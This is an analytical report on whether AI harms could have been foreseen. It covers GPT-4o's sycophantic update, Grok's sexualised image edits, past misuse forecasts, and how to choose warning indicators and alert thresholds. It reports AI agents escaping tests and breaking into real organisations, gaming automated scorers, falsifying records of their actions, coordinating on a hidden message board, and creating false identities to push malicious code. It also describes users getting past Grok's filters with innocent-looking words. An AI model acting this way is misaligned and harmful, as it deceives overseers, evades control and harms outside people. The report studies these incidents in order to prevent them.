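On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many were harmed.

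OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, and did not mention any earlier sign of trouble. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off.

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the new model's behavior. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. The testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model, were less happy, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company had no release test for sycophancy.

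OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive response from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". On OpenAI's account, this case fits Wohlstetter's argument better than the other three, because the testers' unease was vague and the favourable results were evidence on the same question. OpenAI also says it didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, which suggests that nobody in charge foresaw a public embarrassment.

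But the trial with users was a poor way to detect this fault. People often enjoy flattery, so they would probably have liked the update whether it was more helpful or merely more flattering. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it looked at the same kind of ratings, among other results, in such trials. High ratings could therefore mean only that the model had learned to get them. The company could have spotted this weakness in the trial before the launch, because it knew how it had trained the model.

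Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers. That is easier to conclude now that the testers have turned out to be right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers had misgivings about them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight the testers' complaint in April deserved.

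An earlier ChatGPT update may also have been a minor instance. Sam Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior*. But he wrote this after users complained, so it does not show that OpenAI had noticed the fault before April's launch.

Almost everything known about this decision comes from OpenAI, which wrote its account after withdrawing the update. The testers' original notes would show whether "slightly off" was their own phrase or a later, milder summary of their concerns.

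### Grok's image tool

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which has the same parent company as the social network X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) traces how Grok's image tool developed. Grok could make images from August 2024. From about April 2025, anyone on X could ask the @Grok account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December, X users got a button for editing any image on the site, including other people's.

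Complaints about Grok began long before the button appeared. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that people were asking Grok to undress women in photographs on X, and that it replied with pictures of them in bikinis or lingerie. In August a group of American consumer organisations asked regulators to investigate a "spicy" setting in Grok Imagine.

In the days after the button appeared, users made sexualised images of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the number but concluded that sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images were on the companies' services.

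X and xAI told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December, when they became aware that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. They blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". That may explain why their filters failed in December, but not why they became aware of the problem only then, although journalists had been describing a milder version since May.

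The evidence that might have reassured the companies was weak. Grok had safeguards, and people had been able to edit photographs with it for eight months without misuse on this scale. But those months were a poor guide to what would happen next, because xAI had since made the tool better at copying faces and the new button made it much easier to use.

X had also told European regulators that the danger was under control. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", but this isn't evidence that Grok was safe, because the reports had not assessed Grok. Vergnolle also cites press reports of internal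 documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The company responded slowly and unevenly after the images spread. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Elon Musk, who runs both businesses, first laughed at the images. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* describes how X said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but only where such images are illegal.

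The Canadian commissioner found in June 2026 that the companies had obtained no valid consent from the people in the images and had responded inadequately. The companies disagreed, arguing that users were responsible for what they made. The companies have since added safeguards, but the commissioner considered the matter unresolved because they had not shown that the safeguards work. Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, summarises the violation as launching the tool without appropriate safeguards.

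These findings concern privacy law and don't establish what the companies expected in December. The British regulator Ofcom may address that question more directly. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, a duty that took effect in March 2025. Ofcom had reached no provisional finding by mid-October, and the European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

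### The four cases compared

| | Tay | Uber crash | GPT-4o update | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sign and date | Abuse on Twitter, common before March 2016 | Operators' phone use, April 2017 to February 2018; Miller's e-mail, 13 March 2018 | Testers' unease, before 24 April 2025 | Reports of undressed photographs, May 2025; complaint to regulators, August 2025 |
| Who saw it | Anyone who used Twitter | Uber managers; seven executives and lawyers | Expert testers and the people who approved the launch | Journalists and the public; the companies say they became aware on 28 December |
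| Evidence pointing the other way | XiaoIce's record in China; trials with users | About 50,000 trips on the route; few earlier crashes in which the test car hit something | Good automated tests; users liked it | Existing safeguards; no earlier flood of images |
| Decision | Release on Twitter | Continue testing with one person per car | Launch | Add an easy editing button |
| Harm | Racist posts within a day | One death | Several days of flattery and bad encouragement | Millions of sexualised images, by outside estimates |
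| Closest explanation | General danger known, particular attack unclear | Specific danger known, weak response | Conflicting indications | Minor instances visible, risk not assessed |

The Uber and GPT-4o cases differ mainly in how specific the warnings were. Miller named the faults, gave figures that executives could check and said what to change. OpenAI's testers had a feeling that something was off. If they had taken the warnings seriously, Uber's executives could have put a second person in the cars that week, while OpenAI's executives would first have had to ask the testers what they meant. That would have been a modest step, and a few more days of testing would have delayed a routine update only slightly.

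In all four cases, the reassuring evidence came from conditions that no longer applied or from a test that could not detect the fault. Microsoft relied partly on experience in China when it launched on Twitter. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. OpenAI measured users' approval when the danger was that they would approve of the wrong thing, and xAI had made its image tool more powerful and easier to use. Each company could have noticed the problem without hindsight, because it had made the relevant choice itself.

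This weakens the defence that the signs conflicted but doesn't remove it. The people who approved the GPT-4o update had to weigh real data against an impression. Weak evidence can mislead sensible people, especially when it is numerical and the warning against it isn't.

The verdicts on Tay and GPT-4o are less certain than those on Uber and Grok, because they depend on explanations the companies wrote after the outcome. Miller's e-mail, Uber's disciplinary records and the early reports about Grok all date from before the harm.

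### Faults and misuse

The Uber crash and the GPT-4o update were mainly failures of a system and the people supervising it, whereas in the Tay and Grok cases, users set out to make a system do something harmful. That difference affects how much anyone could have predicted.

A fault is usually present before it causes harm, so engineers can look for it. After the Tempe crash, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, moved a dummy with a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model at the same speed. With its factory-fitted emergency braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Uber had switched that braking off in self-driving mode, partly because of radar interference. Uber could have run a similar test on its own car before March 2018 to see how its software responded.

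Tests with ordinary users are much less informative about misuse, because few users would attempt it. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to make a chatbot post racist messages. A trial with 100 people has about a 1% chance of including one of them, but a launch to a million people will include about 100. Only one of them has to find a method that works, and that person can share it with the others.

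People who misuse a system also adapt to its defences. Grok's users looked for words that the filters had missed, whereas a pedestrian does not study a car's software to find movements that confuse it. xAI could not have been expected to list all of those words in advance, but it could much more easily have foreseen that some users would look for them, since people had been asking Grok to undress women for months.

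Predicting that someone among many users will misuse a system is also easier than predicting what one person will do. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics asked whether OpenAI should have recognised one dangerous user among hundreds of millions. Microsoft and xAI had to decide how their systems would respond when someone eventually made an abusive request, which they could do without knowing who it would be.

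The misuse of Grok was less hidden than most misuse, because many people asked @Grok for images in public threads on X, which is run by a sister company of Grok's developer. X could have counted those requests at any time from the spring of 2025.

Oregon and Virginia go further in lawsuits filed in November 2026, alleging that the companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. Virginia claims the companies saw "a market opportunity for more profits". No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the companies understood the risk and accepted it, so the images did not result from a failure of foresight.

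## What was predicted before the harms occurred

Robbie Miller's e-mail to Uber's executives might never have become public if no crash had followed it. Published forecasts avoid part of this problem because they were written before the outcome was known, and anyone can later look for the ones that failed.

### A 2018 forecast of misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 ways criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people. Its 26 authors drew on an Oxford workshop of specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI, although some of their scenarios were already happening on a small scale.

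In the table below, "occurred" means a person or organisation used AI in roughly the way a scenario describes. "Another form" means something similar happened but with an important difference, such as who was behind it. Failed attempts count, because the scenarios describe attacks and not their success. Each judgement needs evidence from 2025 or 2026. "Not occurred" would require a deadline that has passed and good reason to think someone would have noticed the event.

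| Scenario | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated video and audio of state leaders | Occurred | A fake call in President Biden's voice in 2024; political deepfakes in the 2026 US campaign |
| Automated social engineering (manipulating people to get access) | At least in another form | In July 2026 an AI agent invented people to put pressure on a programmer, which nobody had told it to do |
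| Automated discovery of software flaws | At least in another form | In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test through a previously unknown flaw |
| More sophisticated automated hacking | At least in another form | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face and other real organisations |
| Exploiting the AI inside other products | At least in another form | The agent that invented people also hid instructions for other AI systems to follow |
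| Four other digital attacks: bots that overwhelm a website by imitating human visitors; automating criminals' routine work; choosing victims by their likely wealth; copying a company's model by questioning it | Not scored | |
| Five physical attacks: terrorists repurposing commercial systems; giving unskilled attackers expert abilities; small groups doing more damage; robot swarms; attacks from far away or long after the attacker has left | Not scored | |
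| Five political uses: surveillance to suppress dissent; personalised disinformation; finding influential people to bribe or mislead; flooding channels with noise; manipulating what platforms show | Not scored | |

Each judgement of "another form" is a minimum, because a documented case of a criminal using AI in the way predicted would change it to "occurred".

No scenario should be classed as "not occurred", partly because the deadline is unclear. If the forecast covered five years from publication, it ended in February 2023, and the break-ins of 2026 came more than three years late. But in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said the report imagined the next five to ten years, which would put the deadline as late as February 2028.

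For some of the unscored scenarios, there is evidence of what AI can do but not of anyone using it that way. For example, in *Import AI 419*, Jack Clark, another co-author of the 2018 report, describes a Chinese project to test software that follows pedestrians through video. He concludes that most forms of video surveillance now work, but that tracking several people through a fast-moving crowd is still difficult. These findings make the surveillance scenario more plausible, but they don't show a government using AI to suppress dissent.

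The hacking scenarios came closest to the events of 2026, but they differed greatly in intent. The paper covered only people or organisations that set out to undermine someone's security, which nobody did in the 2026 incidents. It left unintended harm to a separate field of research. It stated this limit plainly, so it would be unfair to call it a mistake. But a company that prepared only for these scenarios would have watched for hostile outsiders without monitoring its own agents.

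They did misjudge one harm that they could already see, the pornographic "deepfakes" that people began making with face-swapping software in late 2017. They treated these videos as an early sign that the public would stop trusting video, and not mainly as an injury to the people shown. That injury, which the early videos caused on a smaller scale, was central to the Grok case eight years later.

### GPT-2 and a warning that came early

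In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts. Larger versions followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the policy, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study the risks and benefits.

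OpenAI also used the smaller versions as a trial for the largest. In August OpenAI (2019) wrote that it might change its plan to release the largest model if people used the second-largest maliciously. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the second-largest model's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI released it.

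Two facts cast doubt on whether the precaution prevented the harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, so a determined propagandist had other options. OpenAI also released the full model only nine months after announcing it. If the delay had been preventing a surge of fake news, the surge should have come soon after the release.

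Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, judged in *Import AI 375* that every misuse on the company's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. Some early misuse may have escaped notice. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. A few spammers could have gone unseen, but probably not large numbers of them.

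The warning was therefore early, and the precaution probably prevented little. Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when very few attackers had OpenAI's skill or money. Misuse spread once anyone could type a request into a simple chat window. He also says OpenAI's list of harms left out low-grade text that people publish to make money. The 2018 report came closer because it described bots that flood channels with noise, but it described them as a deliberate attack.

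Acting early also had drawbacks. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, applauded the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted". Clark suspects the policy encouraged rivals to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. He roughly estimates that the cost of training such a model fell more than a hundredfold in five years, so withholding it could only have delayed the spread of similar models.

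In November 2019, OpenAI wrote that misuse would become more likely if generated text became more reliable and coherent. It gave no date, but this has proved more accurate than OpenAI's other predictions.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said AI was amplifying content that could destabilise societies. Many countries held elections that year, so researchers could soon compare this warning with what happened.

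The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. Fakes made with ordinary editing, or "cheap fakes", were also more common. One widely shared video slowed down Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk or unwell. An American group that tracked election falsehoods found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated ones.

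The study is good evidence that AI did not transform political deception in 2024, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on votes. The database holds only cases that somebody noticed, and one convincing fake could matter more than the other 77. Even if people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI, they might not have bothered. The best-known case was a phone message in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made it said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

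PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The political consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have deterred others. Precautions aimed at AI probably prevented much less, because people who wanted to deceive voters could still make simple fakes without it, and many did. AI did not drive the spread of two of the main false stories before the US election, which were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

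These warnings may also have been early. The American Prospect (2026) reported in April that deepfakes were flooding American politics, and that most state laws on them require only disclosure. AI has become more persuasive too. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, describes an experiment in which a Claude model was better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. But answering questions in an experiment is different from choosing a candidate, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that political falsehoods mostly reach people who already agree with them. An increase in deepfakes would fulfil the warnings only if it changed what many voters believe or do.

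Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and a correct forecast of no harm deserves as much credit as a correct warning. They also list similar fears that did not come true, raised before the 2020 election and after the release of GPT-2 and of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Their list includes failed warnings, which Jen Easterly's list of disasters leaves out, but it omits warnings that came true, such as those about AI-made sexual images, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept are a real danger.

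### What surprised informed observers in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, later listed five things she had been wrong about when she started. She knew from OpenAI's first announcement that more than one model was involved, and pictured a few agents escaping separately, or one agent starting several helpers. About 700 agents had joined the attack. She had also heard that agents left each other notes, and assumed this was a garbled account of something harmless, but the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

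Cotra had also thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but most were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Two kinds of behavior were new to her: some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful, and others worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

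Cotra wrote the list after the investigation, so she may not remember her earlier beliefs exactly. But hindsight bias usually leads people to remember expecting what happened, and she reported the opposite. She also had a large advantage over anyone forecasting in June, because she already knew that agents had broken in and who the victim was. She still guessed wrong about the scale, the motive and much of the method.

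The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in its own tests that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to attack a simulated computer network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

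In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

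Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without going outside the exercise. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed.

AISI wrote that the conduct reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The surprise was that an agent would use hacking and deception against real people without anyone asking it to. AISI already had evidence that the models were good at hacking. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests in May, an earlier Mythos model completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, which no model had finished before,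 in 3 of 10.

AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion by the time the misconduct began on 25 July, so AISI had at least one public example of agents attacking real systems during a test. Anthropic did not describe its own incidents until 30 July. The fourth incident it found dated from January 2026 but went unnoticed until August, so nobody could have treated it as a warning.

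### The kind of harm and its particulars

Forecasters in these cases were much better at predicting the kind of harm than when it would happen, how large it would be, who would cause it or how. When the 2018 report came out, its lead author, Miles Brundage, told SecurityWeek that he worried most about terrorists using autonomous drones and about criminals and states automating cyberattacks. Automated break-ins did later happen, but those at Hugging Face began in a company's own tests rather than with criminals or a state.

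Knowing the kind of harm is enough for some decisions. AISI could have limited its agents to a list of approved websites without guessing which software project one of them would attack. It now plans such controls. But it could not have warned that project's maintainer in advance without details that nobody had.

Many decisions also depend on the timing and scale of harm. A law that restricts a technology may be worthwhile if serious harm is a year away but wasteful if it is ten years away. Clark thinks GPT-2 shows that well-informed people can foresee what a technology will make possible, but have a poor record of predicting when the harm will arrive and how bad it will be. He calls this a big problem when people use imagined risks to justify present policies.

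The distinction also limits what a correct forecast can prove about blame. Clark and Dario Amodei, two of the 2018 authors, later helped to found Anthropic, so the company's leaders knew that AI might one day automate hacking. That gave Anthropic a reason to check that its tests were sealed off from the internet, but it does not show that anyone there expected Claude to break into real organisations in 2026.

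### How to score a prediction

A long list of possible harms is almost certain to include some that come true. If each of the 19 scenarios had only a 10% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is still about 86%, and on average about two would. Quoting only those two later would make the predictions look remarkably far-sighted.

Loosely worded predictions are easier to count as successes. One scenario describes AI giving unskilled people the abilities of skilled attackers, for example through self-aiming rifles. A generous judge might count the allegation that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on 3D-printed weapon accessories, though a stricter one would object that advice is not automation. On an even looser reading, the overloading of a server by OpenAI's agents on 4 July could count as a denial-of-service attack.

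Brundage and colleagues did not claim to make definitive forecasts. They wrote that some scenarios might prove impossible or never happen, and that people would invent other, unforeseen misuses. They also expected the threats to grow unless adequate defences appeared, so a year without attacks could mean either that the prediction was wrong or that the defences had worked. These cautions are reasonable in a report meant to prompt preparation, but they also mean that almost no outcome could have proved it wrong.

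A testable forecast needs a deadline, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. For example, the 2018 report could have given a 60% chance that, by the end of February 2023, a court would convict someone of stealing at least $100,000 with a cloned voice. Instead, it cites a survey in which 62% of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That forecast had a deadline, but nobody could have checked whether it came true, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. It also gave no probability, since the 62% was the share of people who agreed.

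Predictions that failed have to count too. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time averages 0.25. Forecasters who predict disaster every year will be right in the year it comes, but their average will also include the years when it didn't.

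In late August 2026, Cotra forecast that within six months leading AI agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. She added an explanation after some readers took her to mean that AI might seize power within six months. Her forecast has a deadline, the end of February 2027, and a rough probability, but it lacks a rule for deciding whether agents have this capability if none is caught using it.

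## How to choose and monitor warning indicators

Many warning indicators are as hard to check as Ajeya Cotra's forecast about rogue AI agents. An indicator is something people measure regularly because they think a change in it warns of harm. A threshold is the level at which they have agreed to act. For example, a driverless-taxi company might count how often its cars enter standing water without slowing down, and keep its cars off flooded roads in any city where this happens twice in a month.

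People often choose indicators just after an accident, when they know exactly which sign would have warned of it. They can then easily pick a sign that fits that accident but would not warn of the next one.

### Begin with the harmless cases

To find good indicators, a company should list every comparable case from some period, including those where no harm followed. After the flood in San Antonio, for example, the list would include every time a taxi encountered standing water, and engineers could look for what was different when one was swept away.

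The break-ins by Anthropic's model Claude show how a list of bad cases alone can mislead. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built the tests in all four incidents, and the tests had an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. A reviewer who saw only those four incidents might treat the partner's name as a warning sign. If every run with an open connection came from that partner, the name adds no information beyond the connection, and Anthropic would do better to monitor connections, because another partner could make the same mistake. To check whether this is the case, Anthropic would have to sort the harmless runs by partner and by connection.

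OpenAI made a comparison of this kind after the Hugging Face intrusion. It looked at how many agents joined the unauthorised message board under different conditions, and found that agents were more likely to join if they had longer to reason. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board had not been solved by any model, so a possible indicator is an agent working for an unusually long time on an unsolved task. This pattern comes from one incident and still needs testing elsewhere.

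The list should not depend on the alarm the company is assessing. If staff examine only the cases that set it off, they will never find the harms it missed. Anthropic's staff missed the fourth incident in their first search and found it only because they were gathering material for METR. Checking a random sample of cases that raised no alarm helps to limit this problem. If 10,000 of them contain no harm, the true rate among such cases is probably below 3 in 10,000. But a sample of that size would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million runs.

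### Fix the definitions, then test on later cases

The taxi company also has to decide what counts as standing water. If engineers settle this after an accident, they can set the depth so that the accident counts and the harmless puddles don't. They should write down the definition, the threshold and the planned response in advance, and name the person who can order that response. If they later have good reason to change the definition, they should count both ways for a while, so they can tell whether the danger has changed or only the method of counting.

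If a company tests many indicators on the same past cases, at least one is likely to seem to work by luck. Suppose it tries 20 useless indicators, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A useless indicator that passed once has only a 5% chance of passing again on new cases, so the company should test its chosen indicator on later cases that it did not use to make the choice.

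Earthquake researchers learned this at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast that the next would come in about 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. They treated the 1934 earthquake, which had come after only 12 years, as an exception. The earthquake they forecast did not come until September 2004.

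Foreshocks also failed as a warning sign at Parkfield. In both 1934 and 1966, a smaller earthquake struck 17 minutes before the main one. When a moderate earthquake hit in October 1992, officials warned the public that there was more than a one in three chance of a magnitude 6 within three days. None came, which does not refute a forecast that gave only a probability. But the 2004 earthquake came without a similar foreshock, so anyone relying on one would have had no warning.

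The researchers had only five intervals and two foreshocks to work from, and treating 1934 as an exception made the pattern look more regular than it was. They were right about the place and approximate size but wrong about the timing, which everyone could see because they had published a deadline.

AI researchers have begun to use later data in a similar way. For *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a program that suggests which past AI incidents are relevant to a new product. They trained it on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024 and tested it on products from the next 20 months. A language model rated its suggestions above those of a simpler method in 85.3% of comparisons, almost the same as the 86.2% for earlier products.

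In the judge's opinion, the program therefore remained useful on products it had not seen. But the judge rated only how relevant the incidents were, and the researchers did not test whether the products later caused similar harm. They could test this by saving the program's warnings today and checking in two years which products had incidents. Their collection of more than 10,000 products could also supply many of the harmless cases that incident databases lack, since most of the products have presumably had no reported incident.

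### Keep a record of dismissed alerts

Staff should log every alert when it arrives, how they explained it and what they did about it. They should add the result later without changing the original explanation. After a year or so, they could use the log to count how many alerts had ended in harm and how often an explanation such as "this is only a hacking test" had been right. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving organisational records, such as who approved a change and which risks the company had accepted, because staff may not be able to explain a decision from technical logs alone.

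Someone should then review the dismissed alerts as a group. At OpenAI, the message-board sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July all involved the same package server, Artifactory. If all three had been in one log, anyone who sorted it by server on 6 July, the day before testing resumed, would have found them together.

This is easy to say now that we know how the agents got out, but in July a reviewer might have found a dozen other servers with three entries each. Reviewers should decide in advance how to group the alerts, perhaps by server, test, model and explanation, and record how many similar groups turned out to be harmless.

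The reviewer should not be the person who dismissed the alerts. If staff have closed 40 alerts with the same explanation, the reviewer could pick five at random and investigate them again. Checking only a sample would also keep the work manageable for a busy team. Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking many alerts heavily burdens staff, and that the burden may grow as AI systems do.

### When a weak sign is reason enough to act

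Even a well-tested indicator will usually leave people unsure whether harm is coming. They can still decide whether to respond by comparing the expected losses with and without a response. Let *p* be the chance of harm if nobody responds, *L* the resulting loss, *C* the cost of responding, and *r* the share of the loss that responding would prevent.

Without a response, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the company pays *C* and still faces the part of the loss that the response cannot avert, so the expected total is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Responding is better when:

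*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

This simplifies to *C* < *prL*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a response costs 1 unit, the harm would cost 200, and the response would prevent half of that harm. Then the company should respond whenever the chance of harm is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 200), which is 1%. If the chance is 3%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 6 units, while responding has an expected cost of 4, including the response itself.

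An ambiguous sign can therefore justify action. But if the chance of harm is 3%, about 97 of every 100 responses will be to signs that no harm would have followed, so the rule doesn't make the harm predictable. Someone who says after an accident that the company should have acted may have to show only that the chance was above 1%, while someone who says the accident was obvious has to show that it was far higher. Both must base the estimate on what people knew before the accident.

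Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which the mock jurors used in the drawbridge experiment, is the same rule with *r* equal to 1. If the bridge operator could have prevented only half the loss, the threshold would have been 20% instead of 10%.

Each false alarm uses up staff time and goodwill, which makes later responses more burdensome. It may also make people slower to believe the next warning, as Israel's chief of staff found in 1973. If *C* rises from 1 to 3 in the example, the threshold rises from 1% to 3%. If a half-hearted response also averts only a quarter of the loss, the threshold becomes 6%. A sign that once justified action may then no longer justify it, even though the danger is the same.

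Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who can either warn a leader now or wait to learn more, given how long the leader would need to respond. Waiting may produce a better estimate of *p*, but *r* usually falls as the harm gets closer. A warning one hour before a flood might give people time to leave town but not to move their belongings.

*L* is often a guess, especially for disasters that have never happened. In the example, someone who thinks the loss would be 2,000 instead of 200 should respond at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. Anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, so it is better to calculate the threshold for a range of losses. A company that counts only its own losses will respond too rarely, because part of the harm falls on other people.

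Weaker evidence is enough to justify a smaller response. OpenAI now applies something like this principle to its most serious alerts. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive one should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing one test for a few hours delays work only slightly, so it is reasonable even if most such alerts turn out to be harmless.

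Under this rule, tracing the alert of 27 June to a hacking test would not have justified letting the test continue, although it is unclear whether that alert would have counted as one of the most serious. The rule also leaves time for harm, because OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a concern. The investigation can take another 30 minutes, so an agent could keep going for an hour. The company is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

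Other responses took much more time or computing. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. These figures give an idea of *C*. To apply the rule, OpenAI would also need to estimate how much harm each measure prevents.

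### Capability thresholds and Astra

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that require stronger precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the framework's highest level for hacking, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

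On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI handled this indicator well. It had defined the threshold years earlier, and it acted while it was still unsure. It also made a new test when Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, because it was concerned that the model might already have seen the material. The new test used 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

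The threshold is vague because people can disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one has to be. OpenAI chose caution when in doubt, but a company in more of a hurry could have used the same wording to argue for waiting.

The threshold also measures what a model can do, which may be a poor guide to what it will do. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, the level below Critical, and some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on it. Most of the others ran on a research model of comparable scale. A company that waited for a Critical rating before watching its agents closely would have had no warning of that intrusion. Companies need separate indicators of how their models behave, such as how often they try to leave their permitted systems.

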